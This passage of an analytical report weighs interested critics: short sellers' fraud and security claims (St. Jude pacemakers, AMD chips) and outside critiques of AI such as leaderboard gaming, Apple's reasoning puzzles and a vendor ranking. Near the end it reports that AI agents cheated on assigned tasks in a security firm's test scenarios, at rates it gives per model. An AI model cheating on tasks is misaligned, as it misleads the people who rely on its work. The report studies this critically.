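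They also used large language models to measure how much of each report concerned fraud. Reports that focused more on fraud preceded larger long-term falls, while claims that a company was overvalued predicted nothing. Appel and Fos found that fraud accusations were no more likely than others to succeed. Fraud reports could still precede larger falls, because a proven fraud probably costs shareholders more than a proven weakness in a product.

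A weak initial market reaction is little reason to dismiss a report. Companies ignored 242 of the reports in Brendel and Ryans's sample, and the average abnormal return over the three days around those reports was roughly zero. Over the following year it was −31%, about the same as for the reports companies answered (−29%). A few extreme price rises may have distorted the three-day average, but the later falls were large.

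Hu and Walther (2020), in *Persistence of Activist Short-Sellers' Performance*, found that short sellers whose past targets' share prices had fallen furthest were not reliably better at predicting the next fall. But some short sellers were consistently better than others at picking companies that were later delisted. Anyone judging a critic by her record should therefore give more weight to what happened to the companies she accused than to how much money she made.

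Investors who bet against a company without publishing anything also provide evidence. Appel and Fos cite work by Karpoff and Lou (2010) showing that short interest, the share of a company's stock that investors have sold short, predicts financial misconduct and litigation. Among the companies Brendel and Ryans studied, short interest averaged 9% three months before the short seller's report and 12% when it appeared, compared with about 2% for listed companies generally.

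In their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, Ahn and colleagues report that returns a year after a fraud accusation were 25 percentage points lower when the shorting beforehand had been heavy than when it had been light, even after they allowed for the short seller's track record. Restated accounts and delistings were also more common after heavy shorting. Heavy shorting may mean that several investors found the same problem independently. It may also mean that one of them told the others, which would make it much weaker confirmation of the accusation.

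### Pseudonymous attacks

The best-known evidence of short and distort comes from *Short and Distort* (Mitts, 2020), a study of critical articles on Seeking Alpha. Mitts examined 2,900 articles about medium-sized and large companies, including 1,720 published under pseudonyms between 2010 and 2017. He matched the pseudonymous articles with similar ones published under real names, then compared what happened to share prices and options trading.

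Prices fell after the pseudonymous articles and then rebounded sharply. Mitts estimates the total mispricing at more than $20.1 billion, or about $12 million per article.

Options trading suggests that somebody profited from the pseudonymous articles. Mitts compared trading in put options, which gain value when a share price falls, and call options, which gain value when it rises, before and after pseudonymous and real-name articles. Holdings of put options were already rising the day before a pseudonymous article appeared. From the second to the fifth day afterwards, trading shifted towards call options. Someone who knew the article was coming and expected its effect to wear off might trade this way. Mitts can't prove that the authors placed these bets, but he notes that only the author, people the author had tipped off and possibly Seeking Alpha's editors would have known about the article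 in advance.

The pattern appeared when readers had no reason to distrust the author, either because the pseudonym was new or because prices had not rebounded after its earlier articles. Once readers began to distrust a pseudonym, it tended to disappear. Mitts also found signs in the writing style that some authors came back under new names. This fits the reputation model of Benabou and Laroque, except that a liar can start again with a clean record by changing pseudonyms.

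Mitts's main example is an article about Insulet, which makes insulin pumps, published on 29 November 2016 under the pseudonym SkyTides. The article said there was evidence that the company had paid off a whistleblower, and that there were allegations that its chief executive had told staff to bribe doctors. Mitts observes that statements like these can be literally true even if the allegations are false. Insulet's shares fell about 7% in two days, from $35.21 to $32.77, but had recovered by 5 December.

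### A short seller's reply to Mitts

Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, attacked the study in a white paper, *Distorting the Shorts* (Block, 2022), after reanalysing Mitts's data, which anyone can download. Block has an obvious interest in defending short sellers. Mitts disclosed in his paper that he works as a paid consultant on disputes about short and distort, so he has an interest too. The Japan Times (2022) reports that in August 2018 Mitts contacted Farmland Partners, a property company whose shares had fallen steeply after an anonymous post. Mitts says he isn't opposed to short selling. Because both men have something to gain, Block's objections are best judged on their merits.

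Block shows that only 359 of the 1,720 pseudonymous articles, or 21%, disclosed a short position. Even if every article with missing information came from a short seller, the share would be about 41%. Many of the others were ordinary investment advice, such as a warning that shares in the restaurant chain Chipotle were too expensive. Mitts replied that some authors could be lying about their positions, and a manipulator would have a reason to. But given these shares, it is hard to treat the whole sample as the work of activist short sellers.

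A more serious objection is that earnings announcements move share prices and attract options trading whether or not anyone publishes a critical article. Block excluded articles by disclosed short sellers and found that the fall and rebound came from 402 articles published within ten days of an earnings announcement. After the other 959 articles, prices fell by an average of only 0.27% over three days. This doesn't settle the matter, because Mitts compared pseudonymous articles with real-name ones, some of which presumably also appeared near earnings announcements. Earnings would explain the difference if pseudonymous authors wrote at those times more often than real-name authors did.

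The result also depends on company size. Mitts included only companies worth at least $2 billion, and Block found no rebound when he lowered the limit to $1.5 billion. Mitts set the limit because small companies' share prices are volatile and slow to adjust, which makes rebounds hard to detect. That is reasonable, but a finding that disappears after a modest change in the sample needs confirmation from other data. It may also be weak evidence about typical short sellers, since only about a quarter of activist campaigns in that period concerned companies worth $2 billion or more.

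Block adds that $20.1 billion is just 0.02% of the companies' combined market value, counting a company again for each article about it. This is a good argument about how severe the problem is, but it doesn't show whether manipulation took place, because a few profitable frauds could barely change an average over 1,720 articles.

Block points out that ten similar companies' shares fell about 5% on average over the same two days, which accounts for much of Insulet's drop. By 5 December, however, those companies had regained only about half of that loss, while Insulet had recovered almost completely. SkyTides had published another article about Insulet two weeks before this one, and the shares rose 5.6% that day. SkyTides told Block that he had traded only 14 option contracts and made about $1,370.

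Block's objections weaken the case for widespread manipulation, but they don't explain all the options trading Mitts found. Neither man measured how many of the articles were false. A price can rebound after a true article if investors already knew the facts, or if they overreacted to a real but minor problem.

### Named critics and lasting reputations

Appel and Fos found no such rebound after campaigns by named hedge funds. The average abnormal return was about −7% from 20 trading days before the announcement to 20 days after, and reached roughly −10% by the hundredth day. To check that the funds hadn't timed their announcements to coincide with other bad news, Appel and Fos looked separately at accusations made at investment conferences, whose dates were set long in advance. Prices fell further in those cases, by about 11%.

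They conclude that the funds' public statements were not manipulative. That is a fair description of the average, but individual funds may still have misled investors. In 2018 the SEC sued the hedge fund adviser Gregory Lemelson, who had not used a pseudonym, alleging that he had made false statements about Ligand Pharmaceuticals to push down its shares (Mitts, *Short and Distort*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

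Pseudonymous critics can also be reliable. Anonymous authors wrote 56 of the 351 reports in Brendel and Ryans's sample, and the companies they accused fared no differently from the rest. All of these authors had published more than one report, so they had a reputation to protect even though nobody knew who they were. Block's reanalysis supports this, since prices did not rebound after the 359 pseudonymous articles whose authors disclosed a short position.

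For critiques of AI models, how long a critic has used a name, and their record under it, may therefore matter more than whether it is their legal name. A pseudonymous tester with five years of published results has a reputation to lose, unlike someone who created an account last week. Disclosing a bet is also not a sign of dishonesty in these data. A good record doesn't prove honesty, though, because in Mitts's data the suspicious trading also occurred when a pseudonym had built up some credibility.

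### How long the truth takes to affect the price

Stock returns look much alike at first for accusations that are later confirmed and those that are not. In Appel and Fos's data, the average abnormal return from 20 trading days before the announcement to 20 days after was −10.8% for campaigns that later succeeded and −6.9% for the others. Returns varied so much between campaigns that chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

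An observer can learn very little from such a small difference. Suppose she gives an accusation a 34% chance of succeeding, then sees the share price fall 20%. If returns in both groups follow a bell curve with the spread found in the full sample, she should raise her estimate to only about 35%. A journalist who judges an accusation by how far the share price falls is therefore making a mistake.

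The gap grows with time, and after 200 days returns were about 25 percentage points lower for the successful campaigns. Appel and Fos warn against reading too much into this, because they sorted the campaigns by what happened later. In the EZChip campaign, for example, Cisco's announcement both confirmed the accusation and caused the 18% fall, so a price drop was almost certain once the campaign was coded as a success. Some of the gap would probably remain in a comparison that avoided this problem, but nobody has shown how much.

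If the figures are roughly right, a short seller with a $10 million position earns about $390,000 more from an accusation that later succeeds than from one that fails if she covers after 20 days, and about $2.5 million more if she waits 200 days. This difference is the part of the payoff formula that depends on being right. Someone who covers within two or three days, as Chen found that many European funds did, gives up nearly all of it. Her accusation may still be true, but her profit is no evidence of that. A rule requiring critics to hold their bets would need a holding period of months to change her incentives much.

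## Two security disclosures tied to short positions: pacemakers and AMD chips

Confirming an accounting fraud can take years, but an expert can often check a security flaw within days by trying the attack. Short sellers bet on claims of security flaws in heart implants in 2016 and in computer chips in 2018. Outside experts tested both sets of claims, and their results show which parts of each accusation were sound.

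### MedSec takes its findings to Muddy Waters

St. Jude Medical, a Minnesota company, made pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, which can shock a heart back into rhythm. Many patients had its bedside transmitter, Merlin@home, which collected data from the implant by radio and sent it to their doctors. In April 2016 Abbott Laboratories agreed to buy St. Jude for $25 billion, or about $85 a share.

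MedSec, a security start-up, examined heart devices from four manufacturers and judged St. Jude's to be by far the least secure, according to SecurityWeek's *Security Firm Discloses Medical Device Flaws as Part of Investment Strategy*. MedSec approached Muddy Waters, Carson Block's short-selling firm, instead of using St. Jude's email address for reporting flaws. Block agreed to hire MedSec as a consultant, license its research and pay it a percentage of any profit from his bet against St. Jude, as Finkle (2016) reported in *St. Jude says report by short sellers 'false and misleading'*.

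Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August 2016 and disclosed both its short position and MedSec's share of the profits. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)* reprints the opening pages, in which Muddy Waters wrote that attackers about 50 feet away could use the transmitters to make implants malfunction or to drain their batteries. It added that "low level hackers" could apparently exploit key flaws. Muddy Waters also saw a "strong possibility" that St. Jude would have to recall the devices, which had brought in 46% of its 2015 revenue, and stop selling them for at least two years. Block thought the shares could fall to $55 or lower if the Abbott deal collapsed, according to Healthcare Dive.

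The shares fell as much as 10% that day and closed down about 5%, at $77.82. By 7 September they had recovered to $79.18, so a short seller who covered on the first day would have earned more than one who waited two weeks.

### St. Jude and other researchers dispute the evidence

St. Jude's chief technology officer called the allegations "absolutely untrue". The company said a day later that most of them applied to older transmitters without its security updates.

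Researchers at the University of Michigan then examined a screenshot that Muddy Waters had offered as evidence of a successful attack. The university's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016) reports that they got the same error messages from a defibrillator that simply wasn't connected to heart tissue. In a follow-up, *Correlation is Not Causation*, they measured the device's electrical output and found that it kept pacing normally while the messages were on the screen.

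Kevin Fu, who spoke for the team, called the Muddy Waters report inconclusive but said he wasn't calling it false. The team had no financial ties to St. Jude, MedSec or Muddy Waters, though Fu may have had a commercial interest because he had co-founded a start-up in medical device security. The security expert Robert Graham went further than Fu and accused Muddy Waters of "misleading details and outright lies" (quoted in Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*).

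Muddy Waters replied that it had withheld details to avoid helping attackers, according to HIPAA Journal. That was a good reason, but the secrecy left doctors with a screenshot that didn't support the claim and no way to check the rest.

On 7 September St. Jude sued Muddy Waters, MedSec and three of their principals for defamation in federal court. It asked the judge to take away their trading profits and award triple damages under a law against false statements about commercial products, according to the Star Tribune's *Twin Cities-based St. Jude Medical sues Muddy Waters over security allegation* (2016).

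### The defendants hire outside experts

The defendants hired the security consultancy Bishop Fox, whose team repeated MedSec's work. *Preliminary Expert Report of Carl D. Livitt* (Livitt, 2016) describes that effort to the court. The team worked in MedSec's offices, on devices MedSec supplied, following MedSec's instructions, and ran no tests of its own design. Using a modified transmitter, it made a defibrillator deliver a shock and switched off the device's treatment. St. Jude had stated in its lawsuit that the transmitters couldn't change treatment settings, which Livitt called "demonstrably false". He found the defendants' statements about security "by and large, accurate".

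The team measured a range of only about 10 feet, a fifth of what Muddy Waters had claimed. Livitt calculated that better antennas could extend the range to about 45 feet, and that specialized radio equipment might reach 100 feet, but nobody had demonstrated either.

Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins cryptographer who was on the team, writes in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* that repeating the attack with a second transmitter took less than three hours and needed only a laptop and inexpensive tools. But he calls an attack on many patients at once through St. Jude's servers "strictly hypothetical", because MedSec had not identified a flaw that would let anyone take over those servers.

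Because MedSec supplied both the equipment and the instructions, the exercise tested well whether the attack worked but revealed little about how likely anyone was to attempt it on a patient.

### US agencies confirm the flaws

On 9 January 2017, days after Abbott completed the purchase, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and ICS-CERT confirmed a flaw in the transmitter. ICS-CERT is a Department of Homeland Security team that handles flaws in industrial and medical equipment. Its *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017) credits MedSec with discovering the flaw and rates its severity 8.9 out of 10. It adds that an attacker would need high skill and that ICS-CERT knew of no public tool for exploiting the flaw. St. Jude, which had validated the flaw itself, released a fix the same day.

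In *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices*, Mezher (2017) pointed out that the recall and sales halt had not happened. The FDA told patients to keep using their transmitters because the health benefits outweighed the risk. MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, objected that serious flaws remained, including some that could let an attacker send unauthorized commands to an implant.

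She was right. In August 2017 the FDA confirmed that an intruder could reprogram the pacemakers and announced a recall of 465,000 of them in the US. According to BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017), which reprints the FDA's notice, the recall was a software update that took about three minutes in a clinic. The FDA advised against removing the implants and knew of no patient harmed by an attacker. At the failure rate St. Jude had seen with earlier updates, installing this one in every affected pacemaker would have disabled about 14 of them.

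Abbott extended the update to defibrillators in April 2018, 20 months after Muddy Waters published.

Abbott had inherited the lawsuit and continued it after the agencies confirmed the flaws. In May 2017 Muddy Waters posted part of a settlement proposal that would have barred the firm from telling the FDA or Homeland Security about flaws in Abbott's devices unless it was subpoenaed. According to the Star Tribune's *Muddy Waters takes to Twitter in latest dispute with Abbott Labs* (2017), Abbott replied that it had only wanted advance notice and that Muddy Waters had left out a sentence disclaiming any wish to interfere with government inquiries. The companies "quietly settled" in February 2018, according to Medtech Insight's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*, so the case ended without a verdict on whether the report was defamatory.

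### CTS Labs, Viceroy and AMD

In March 2018 CTS Labs, an Israeli security firm with six employees, announced 13 flaws in processors made by AMD. It had given AMD 24 hours' notice, when the industry standard was at least 90 days. Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* reports that someone had registered the web address for the publicity campaign at least three weeks earlier. CTS warned that the flaws "could potentially put lives at risk" but published no technical details. It wrote in a disclaimer that it "may have" an economic interest in the shares of companies it reported on, so readers couldn't tell whether it had bet against AMD.

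About half an hour later, the short seller Viceroy Research published "AMD: The Obituary", which declared AMD's shares worth $0.00 and predicted bankruptcy. Viceroy disclosed its short position. CTS and Viceroy denied working together, and Viceroy's founder, Fraser Perring, said an anonymous source had sent him the CTS report.

Perring told Reuters, in a story carried by Insurance Journal, that the report arrived at about 4 p.m. on Monday, the day before publication, but he told Motherboard that it arrived the previous week. The timing matters because short selling of AMD rose by about 15 million shares on that Monday and the Friday before it. If Viceroy received the report only on Monday afternoon, somebody else must have made Friday's trades. CTS had also shared its findings with paying clients, whom it refused to name. The trading figures don't show who placed the bets or whether they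 knew about the flaws.

Whoever they were, they made little or nothing if they covered at the end of the day, because AMD's shares closed up 1%.

The flaws were real. Before publishing, CTS paid the security firm Trail of Bits $16,000 for a review, and one of the firm's analysts spent a week on the technical reports and attack code. Trail of Bits confirmed that the attacks worked but saw "no immediate risk" for most users, because an attacker would first need administrator access, which usually means having already broken into the system.

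Check Point, a larger security company that took no payment, confirmed two of the flaws and called the way CTS disclosed them "very irresponsible", according to SecurityWeek's *AMD Chip Flaws Confirmed by More Researchers*. Alex Ionescu, an independent researcher, also confirmed the findings and warned that they could matter more in cloud computing, where many customers share machines.

### Which claims held up

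The table separates the existence claims from the claims about severity and about the company's value.

| Claim | Type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| St. Jude's implants accept dangerous commands from unauthorized equipment | Existence | Bishop Fox's team reproduced the attack, and the FDA confirmed the danger |
| Attacks work from about 50 feet | Severity | Testers measured about 10 feet |
| Low-level hackers could exploit key flaws | Severity | Disputed: Livitt found it fairly easy to take control of a transmitter, but ICS-CERT said its flaw required high skill |
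| St. Jude may have to recall its devices and could lose nearly half its revenue for two years | Severity and valuation | The recall was a three-minute software update |
| AMD's processors have serious security flaws | Existence | Trail of Bits, Check Point and Ionescu each confirmed flaws |
| The AMD flaws could put lives at risk | Severity | Attackers need administrator access first, and many experts thought CTS had exaggerated |
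| AMD is worth nothing | Valuation | AMD did not go bankrupt |

The claims that the flaws existed held up much better than the others. One likely reason is that an expert can quickly show that an attack doesn't work, whereas a claim about severity is partly a forecast of what attackers, regulators and customers will do. A short seller also has more reason to exaggerate severity, since a real flaw that does little harm won't move the share price.

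Muddy Waters predicted a recall that would stop sales for two years. When the recall came in 2017, St. Jude's factories began installing the update in new pacemakers. Someone who checked only whether a recall happened could count the prediction as a success, even though it was wrong about the severity. Block's $55 valuation is harder to score, because it depended on the Abbott deal failing and the deal went through.

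That the critics exaggerated the flaws doesn't mean the flaws were harmless. St. Jude called the risk of an attack "extremely low" in January 2017, yet the FDA thought hundreds of thousands of implants were worth updating. A reader who dismissed the whole accusation because of the bad screenshot would have made a worse mistake than one who believed the flaw was real and ignored the revenue forecast.

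The experts the critics paid proved reliable about whether the flaws existed, and they didn't simply repeat their clients' claims about severity. Dan Guido, who ran Trail of Bits, vouched for the AMD bugs "regardless of the hype". Green wrote that most people were unlikely to face a sophisticated attack on their implants. Both valued their reputations more than a single fee, which is probably why their word was useful.

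### The ethics of trading on an unfixed flaw

The main objection is that the trader profits immediately while users remain exposed. Patients couldn't repair a pacemaker or easily replace it. They waited more than four months for the first fix and a year for the pacemaker update. Meanwhile, anyone who wanted to attack the devices knew there were flaws to find.

Frightened patients can also harm themselves. Hemal Nayak, a heart specialist on MedSec's board, was advising his patients to unplug their transmitters, and Muddy Waters publicized his advice. A cardiologist on the Michigan team warned against unplugging them because studies had linked home monitoring to fewer medical problems. The first fix also went out automatically to transmitters that were plugged in and connected, so patients who unplugged theirs would have missed it.

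The payment arrangement made this worse. MedSec received a share of the profits, so it stood to earn more if the alarm lasted until Muddy Waters closed its short position, and a quick repair could have cost it money. In AMD's case, paying clients may have learned of the flaws before the company that had to fix them. Anyone who traded on that knowledge did so at the expense of investors who lacked it. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, warned against a future in which short selling drives security research.

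MedSec replied that a private warning would have failed. Bone said St. Jude "would sweep this under the rug", and Muddy Waters pointed out that Homeland Security had already investigated the company's devices in 2014. In a blog post quoted in SecurityWeek's *Muddy Waters, MedSec Respond to St. Jude Lawsuit*, Bone wrote that MedSec had given the details privately to the FDA and Homeland Security when the report came out, and had offered to help St. Jude fix the problems.

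Later evidence supports her suspicion. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017) to Abbott describes an April 2014 security assessment that St. Jude had commissioned from an outside firm. The firm had identified an exploitable hazard in the defibrillators, apparently the same weakness that MedSec later found. St. Jude failed to treat it as a hazard and rated several other poorly controlled risks as acceptable. A company that underrated a warning it had paid for might well have done the same with one from a stranger. But St. Jude had issued seven security updates for the transmitter since 2013, so it didn't ignore security altogether.

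Fear of a lawsuit is a weaker justification. St. Jude sued people who had publicly bet against it, which is little evidence of how it would have treated a researcher who reported a flaw by email.

Even if MedSec was right about St. Jude, that justifies only going around the company. MedSec could have taken its findings to the FDA, waited for a fix and then published, without anyone betting on the shares. To defend the bet, it would need to argue that nobody else would have paid for the research, but there are other ways to fund such work, including bug bounties. The argument for a bet is strongest when the maker has already ignored a private warning and a regulator has the details. CTS had much less of an excuse than MedSec, since AMD had never heard of the firm and had one day to respond.

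### From implants and chips to AI models

A hospital that reads an alarming critique of its AI model is in much the same position as the patients who were told to unplug their transmitters. Switching the model off has downsides too, and it may be safer to keep using it with extra supervision while experts check the claim.

The conditions of an attack matter for AI models as much as they did for AMD's chips. A critic might show that a model will reveal patients' records, but only to someone who can already rewrite its standing instructions. The flaw would be real, but an intruder with that much control might be able to read the records anyway.

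Flaws in AI models may take more or less time to repair than those in pacemakers did. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can sometimes fix a flaw for every user within days, so the public gains less from early publication and loses little if the developer gets a short period of notice first. If the developer has released the model for download, it can't force people to update their copies, and some copies will keep the flaw indefinitely.

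Two cases are too few to estimate how often security claims from short sellers are true. Even if half of such claims were false, two chosen at random would both be true a quarter of the time. These two cases also attracted unusual attention, and a false claim that investors ignored would be much harder to find. The cases also do not show that short positions cause exaggeration, because security vendors with no bet on a share price also gain from alarming people.

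The short sellers' better record on whether flaws existed may also offer less reassurance about critiques of AI. MedSec needed to make its attack work only once to prove that the flaw was real. Nearly every language model will occasionally give dangerous medical advice, so a critic who produces one example has proved very little. A hospital needs to know how often this happens in ordinary use and whether staff would notice. Those are questions of severity, on which both short sellers were least reliable.

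## How outside critiques of AI companies and models have held up

No published study appears to measure how often outside critiques of AI models prove right. The confirmation rate of about a third for short sellers comes from accusations against listed companies, and there is no good reason to expect the same rate for claims that a chatbot gives wrong answers. However, other people have looked into a handful of well-known critiques. The six cases below come from different kinds of interested critic and are not a representative sample.

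### Culper Research and Nvidia's Chinese customers

In May 2026 the short seller Culper Research (2026) published "The China Problem", a report on the chip maker Nvidia. Culper disclosed a short position and told readers to assume that it would probably trade the shares as soon as the report was out. US rules had effectively banned Nvidia from selling AI chips to Chinese companies since April 2025, and Nvidia said its Chinese business had fallen to zero. Culper's central claim was that Chinese demand still produced more than 20% of Nvidia's revenue from computing chips in the financial year ending in January 2026. According to Culper, smugglers took some of the chips into China, and companies in South-East Asia bought others to serve Chinese users.

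Much of the evidence concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Culper called Nvidia's largest chip buyer in the region, and came from filings and trade records that anyone can check. Megaspeed's balance sheet had grown from $33 million to $3.0 billion during 2024, almost entirely through deposits from an unnamed source. Its Malaysian subsidiary had pledged its whole business as collateral to a company owned by Alibaba, and trade records showed the subsidiary importing $4.6 billion of equipment in 14 months.

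The 20% figure has weaker support. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp* reprints Culper's defense of it, which relies mainly on two analysts' estimates and a former Nvidia employee's guess of "20% to 40%". One of the analysts was describing sales before the ban, so that estimate can't show what happened after it.

By a rough calculation, the documents cover less than a quarter of the claimed sales, and the rest depends on estimates. Estrada (2026), in *A Short Seller Says China Drove “Over 20%” of Nvidia’s Compute Sales*, puts 20% of the year's revenue at about $32 billion. The suspect shipments Maher lists in *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA* total roughly $7.4 billion, which includes some 2024 sales and assumes that every server ended up serving Chinese users.

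Nvidia's figures don't refute the claim either. In a filing for the quarter ending July 2026, the company said shipments of its Hopper chips to China were under 1% of data-centre revenue. Estrada points out that this figure covers one product line in one quarter. It also leaves out chips that a Malaysian buyer later moves to China, because Nvidia records those as sales outside China. Maher adds that Nvidia sorts its revenue by where the customer is headquartered, so a chip sold to a server maker in California counts as a US sale wherever it ends up.

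Evidence published since May has done more to weaken Nvidia's denials of smuggling than to support the 20% figure. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. But according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia chips in November 2025, and that a count Nvidia gave US officials was 50,000 chips short. In November 2026, the US government confirmed that it was criminally investigating Megaspeed (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Prosecutors had made no charges public by 1 December.

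An independent estimate is consistent with Culper's figure but doesn't confirm it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the power of one Nvidia H100 chip each), with a median of 660,000. Assuming a price of $25,000 per unit, the median is worth $16.5 billion and the range is about $7 billion to $40 billion. Culper's annual figure looks high by comparison, because these chips arrived over more than one year, but it also includes chips that stay abroad and serve Chinese customers from there.

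Other signs of official interest add little evidence for the allegation. A document on the Senate Banking Committee's website repeats the 20% figure but attributes it to Culper. The SEC is looking into Nvidia's accounting, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* says the inquiry is at an early stage and any link to how Nvidia reports sales by country is unclear.

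Culper became famous for a secondary point in its report, which described an "uncomfortably close relationship" between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive. In November Huang admitted to an affair with her and resigned. Evertiq notes that neither the US nor Singapore has confirmed reports that a foreign intelligence service targeted him, and that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that she had committed any offence. Culper was right that the two were close, but *Meet the short seller that flagged Nvidia's 'significant China problem'* (Hong, 2026) observes that Culper had not established a romance.

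Culper deserves only limited credit. Nvidia's shares rose about 2.7% on the day of the report. By mid-November they were 27.9% below their May peak, and much of that loss came when the affair became public. Culper also forecast a "massive air gap" in Nvidia's sales as Chinese demand dried up, but quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion, 6.5% above analysts' expectations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Q3 2027* (2026). The forecast has been wrong so far, but the 20% figure could still be right, because buyers elsewhere may have taken any chips Chinese customers stopped buying.

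Culper's next target in the industry was Cerebras, another AI chip maker. EconoTimes' *Culper Research Discloses Short Position in Cerebras Systems* (2026) reported the position on 28 October. Culper's Nvidia report is useful for judging how far to trust it on Cerebras. One of that report's secondary claims was borne out, one central claim is unresolved, and one forecast has failed so far.

Short reports on AI companies have mostly been about accounts, customers and supply chains, and none seems to rest on tests of a language model. The Nvidia report, for example, doesn't cover how well the chips work or how any AI model behaves. This may change now that Anthropic's shares trade, but for now the evidence on critiques of models has to come from critics other than short sellers.

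### Cohere and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site's operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a ranking that developers like to advertise. In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, accused the site of favouring a few large companies. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a rival developer. Others were at universities such as Princeton and Stanford and had less to gain.

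"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly accused Chatbot Arena of letting some developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. The researchers identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4, partly by asking anonymous models who had made them. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the voting data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had together received about 30%.

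LMArena replied that it published scores only for models the public could use, and that any developer was welcome to submit more versions. Its co-founder Ion Stoica told TechCrunch that the paper contained "inaccuracies" and "questionable analysis". A Google DeepMind researcher disputed the count for his company. LMArena also had interests, because it had just become a company and depended on the cooperation of the developers it ranked.

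Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagreed most about how much luck raises the score when a developer tests several versions of a model and picks the best. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each score by about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. But if the versions really differ in quality, picking the highest scorer mostly finds a better model. LMArena compared this to a basketball league's best shooter, who isn't simply lucky. Singh and colleagues had some evidence for luck. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. That 17-point gap is enough to change a model's rank, but it doesn't show how much of Meta's advantage was luck.

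Singh and colleagues' finding that training on Arena data could improve a model's performance by up to 112% was easier to misread. The figure is the relative increase in win rate, from 23.5% to 49.9%, on a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model. This is good evidence that the data help with the kind of questions Arena users ask, but it doesn't show that a model's place on the live leaderboard would improve nearly as much.

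The claim that LMArena allowed private testing has held up well, since LMArena defended the practice rather than denying it. Meta had also provided an embarrassing example earlier that month with Llama 4. It submitted a version tuned for conversation, which reached second place, but the version it released to the public later ranked about 32nd. LMArena tightened its rules, saying Meta had misread its policy, and later promised to change how it chose which models to show voters. How far private testing distorted the overall ranking remains in dispute.

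### Apple's puzzles

Apple's interest was less clear. When Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025, the company was behind its competitors in AI and had recently delayed an upgrade to Siri. A paper that made other companies' models look weak was convenient for Apple. But Apple also offered OpenAI's ChatGPT to its customers, so it did not clearly gain from criticizing those models.

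"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle with adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. The models did well on medium puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on harder ones. They also wrote less working as they neared failure, and giving them the solution method barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits, and many people took the title to mean that the reasoning was fake.

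*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a rebuttal by Alex Lawsen with an Anthropic model credited as co-author, appeared within days. It argued that the longest answers would not fit within the models' output limits and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. It also reported that models could write a short program that solved a tower of 15 disks. Lawsen later said he had meant the paper partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but the paper was right that some of the puzzles were impossible, and Apple had counted models as failing when they did not solve them.

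The output limit explains less of the models' failures. A tower of *n* disks needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If each move takes 10 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not for 13, so failures on the largest towers mean little. But the models began to fail at around eight disks, which takes only 255 moves and would fit easily.

Small slips might be a better explanation. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish a five-disk tower in 73% of attempts and an eight-disk tower in 8%. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is no worse at any single move. People make slips in long calculations too, which is why they use paper or a computer.

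In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of Apple's puzzles. Models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when the researchers let them work in stages. When a river crossing had a solution, they could handle more than 100 pairs of travellers. Apple's narrower finding therefore held for the first puzzle but not the second. The broad reading of Apple's paper has held up poorly, because later models have proved conjectures that mathematicians had long failed to settle.

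### A security vendor that ranks its own clients

In early December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public ranking of how often AI agents misbehave in its tests. One measure is how often agents cheat on assigned tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

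Gray Swan sells AI security testing and protection, so it gains when companies worry about their agents. It has also worked for developers it ranks. Anthropic used a Gray Swan benchmark in its 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4.5. Gray Swan's link with OpenAI is closer. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety committee. OpenAI's model ranked first, so a buyer comparing the top few models would want to know about the connection, though none of this means that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI's model.

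The gap between 0.8% and 50.9% is hard to attribute to a favorable choice of scenarios, but the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% could be due to one. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, so adding or dropping a single scenario could change the order of the top models.

The ranking is also weak evidence about developers as a whole, because Google's two models were 55 percentage points apart, far more than the difference between Google's better model and Anthropic's. The tracker is only days old, and other researchers have had hardly any time to repeat the tests, so it is too early to judge whether it is right.

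### Chatbots' answers about voting

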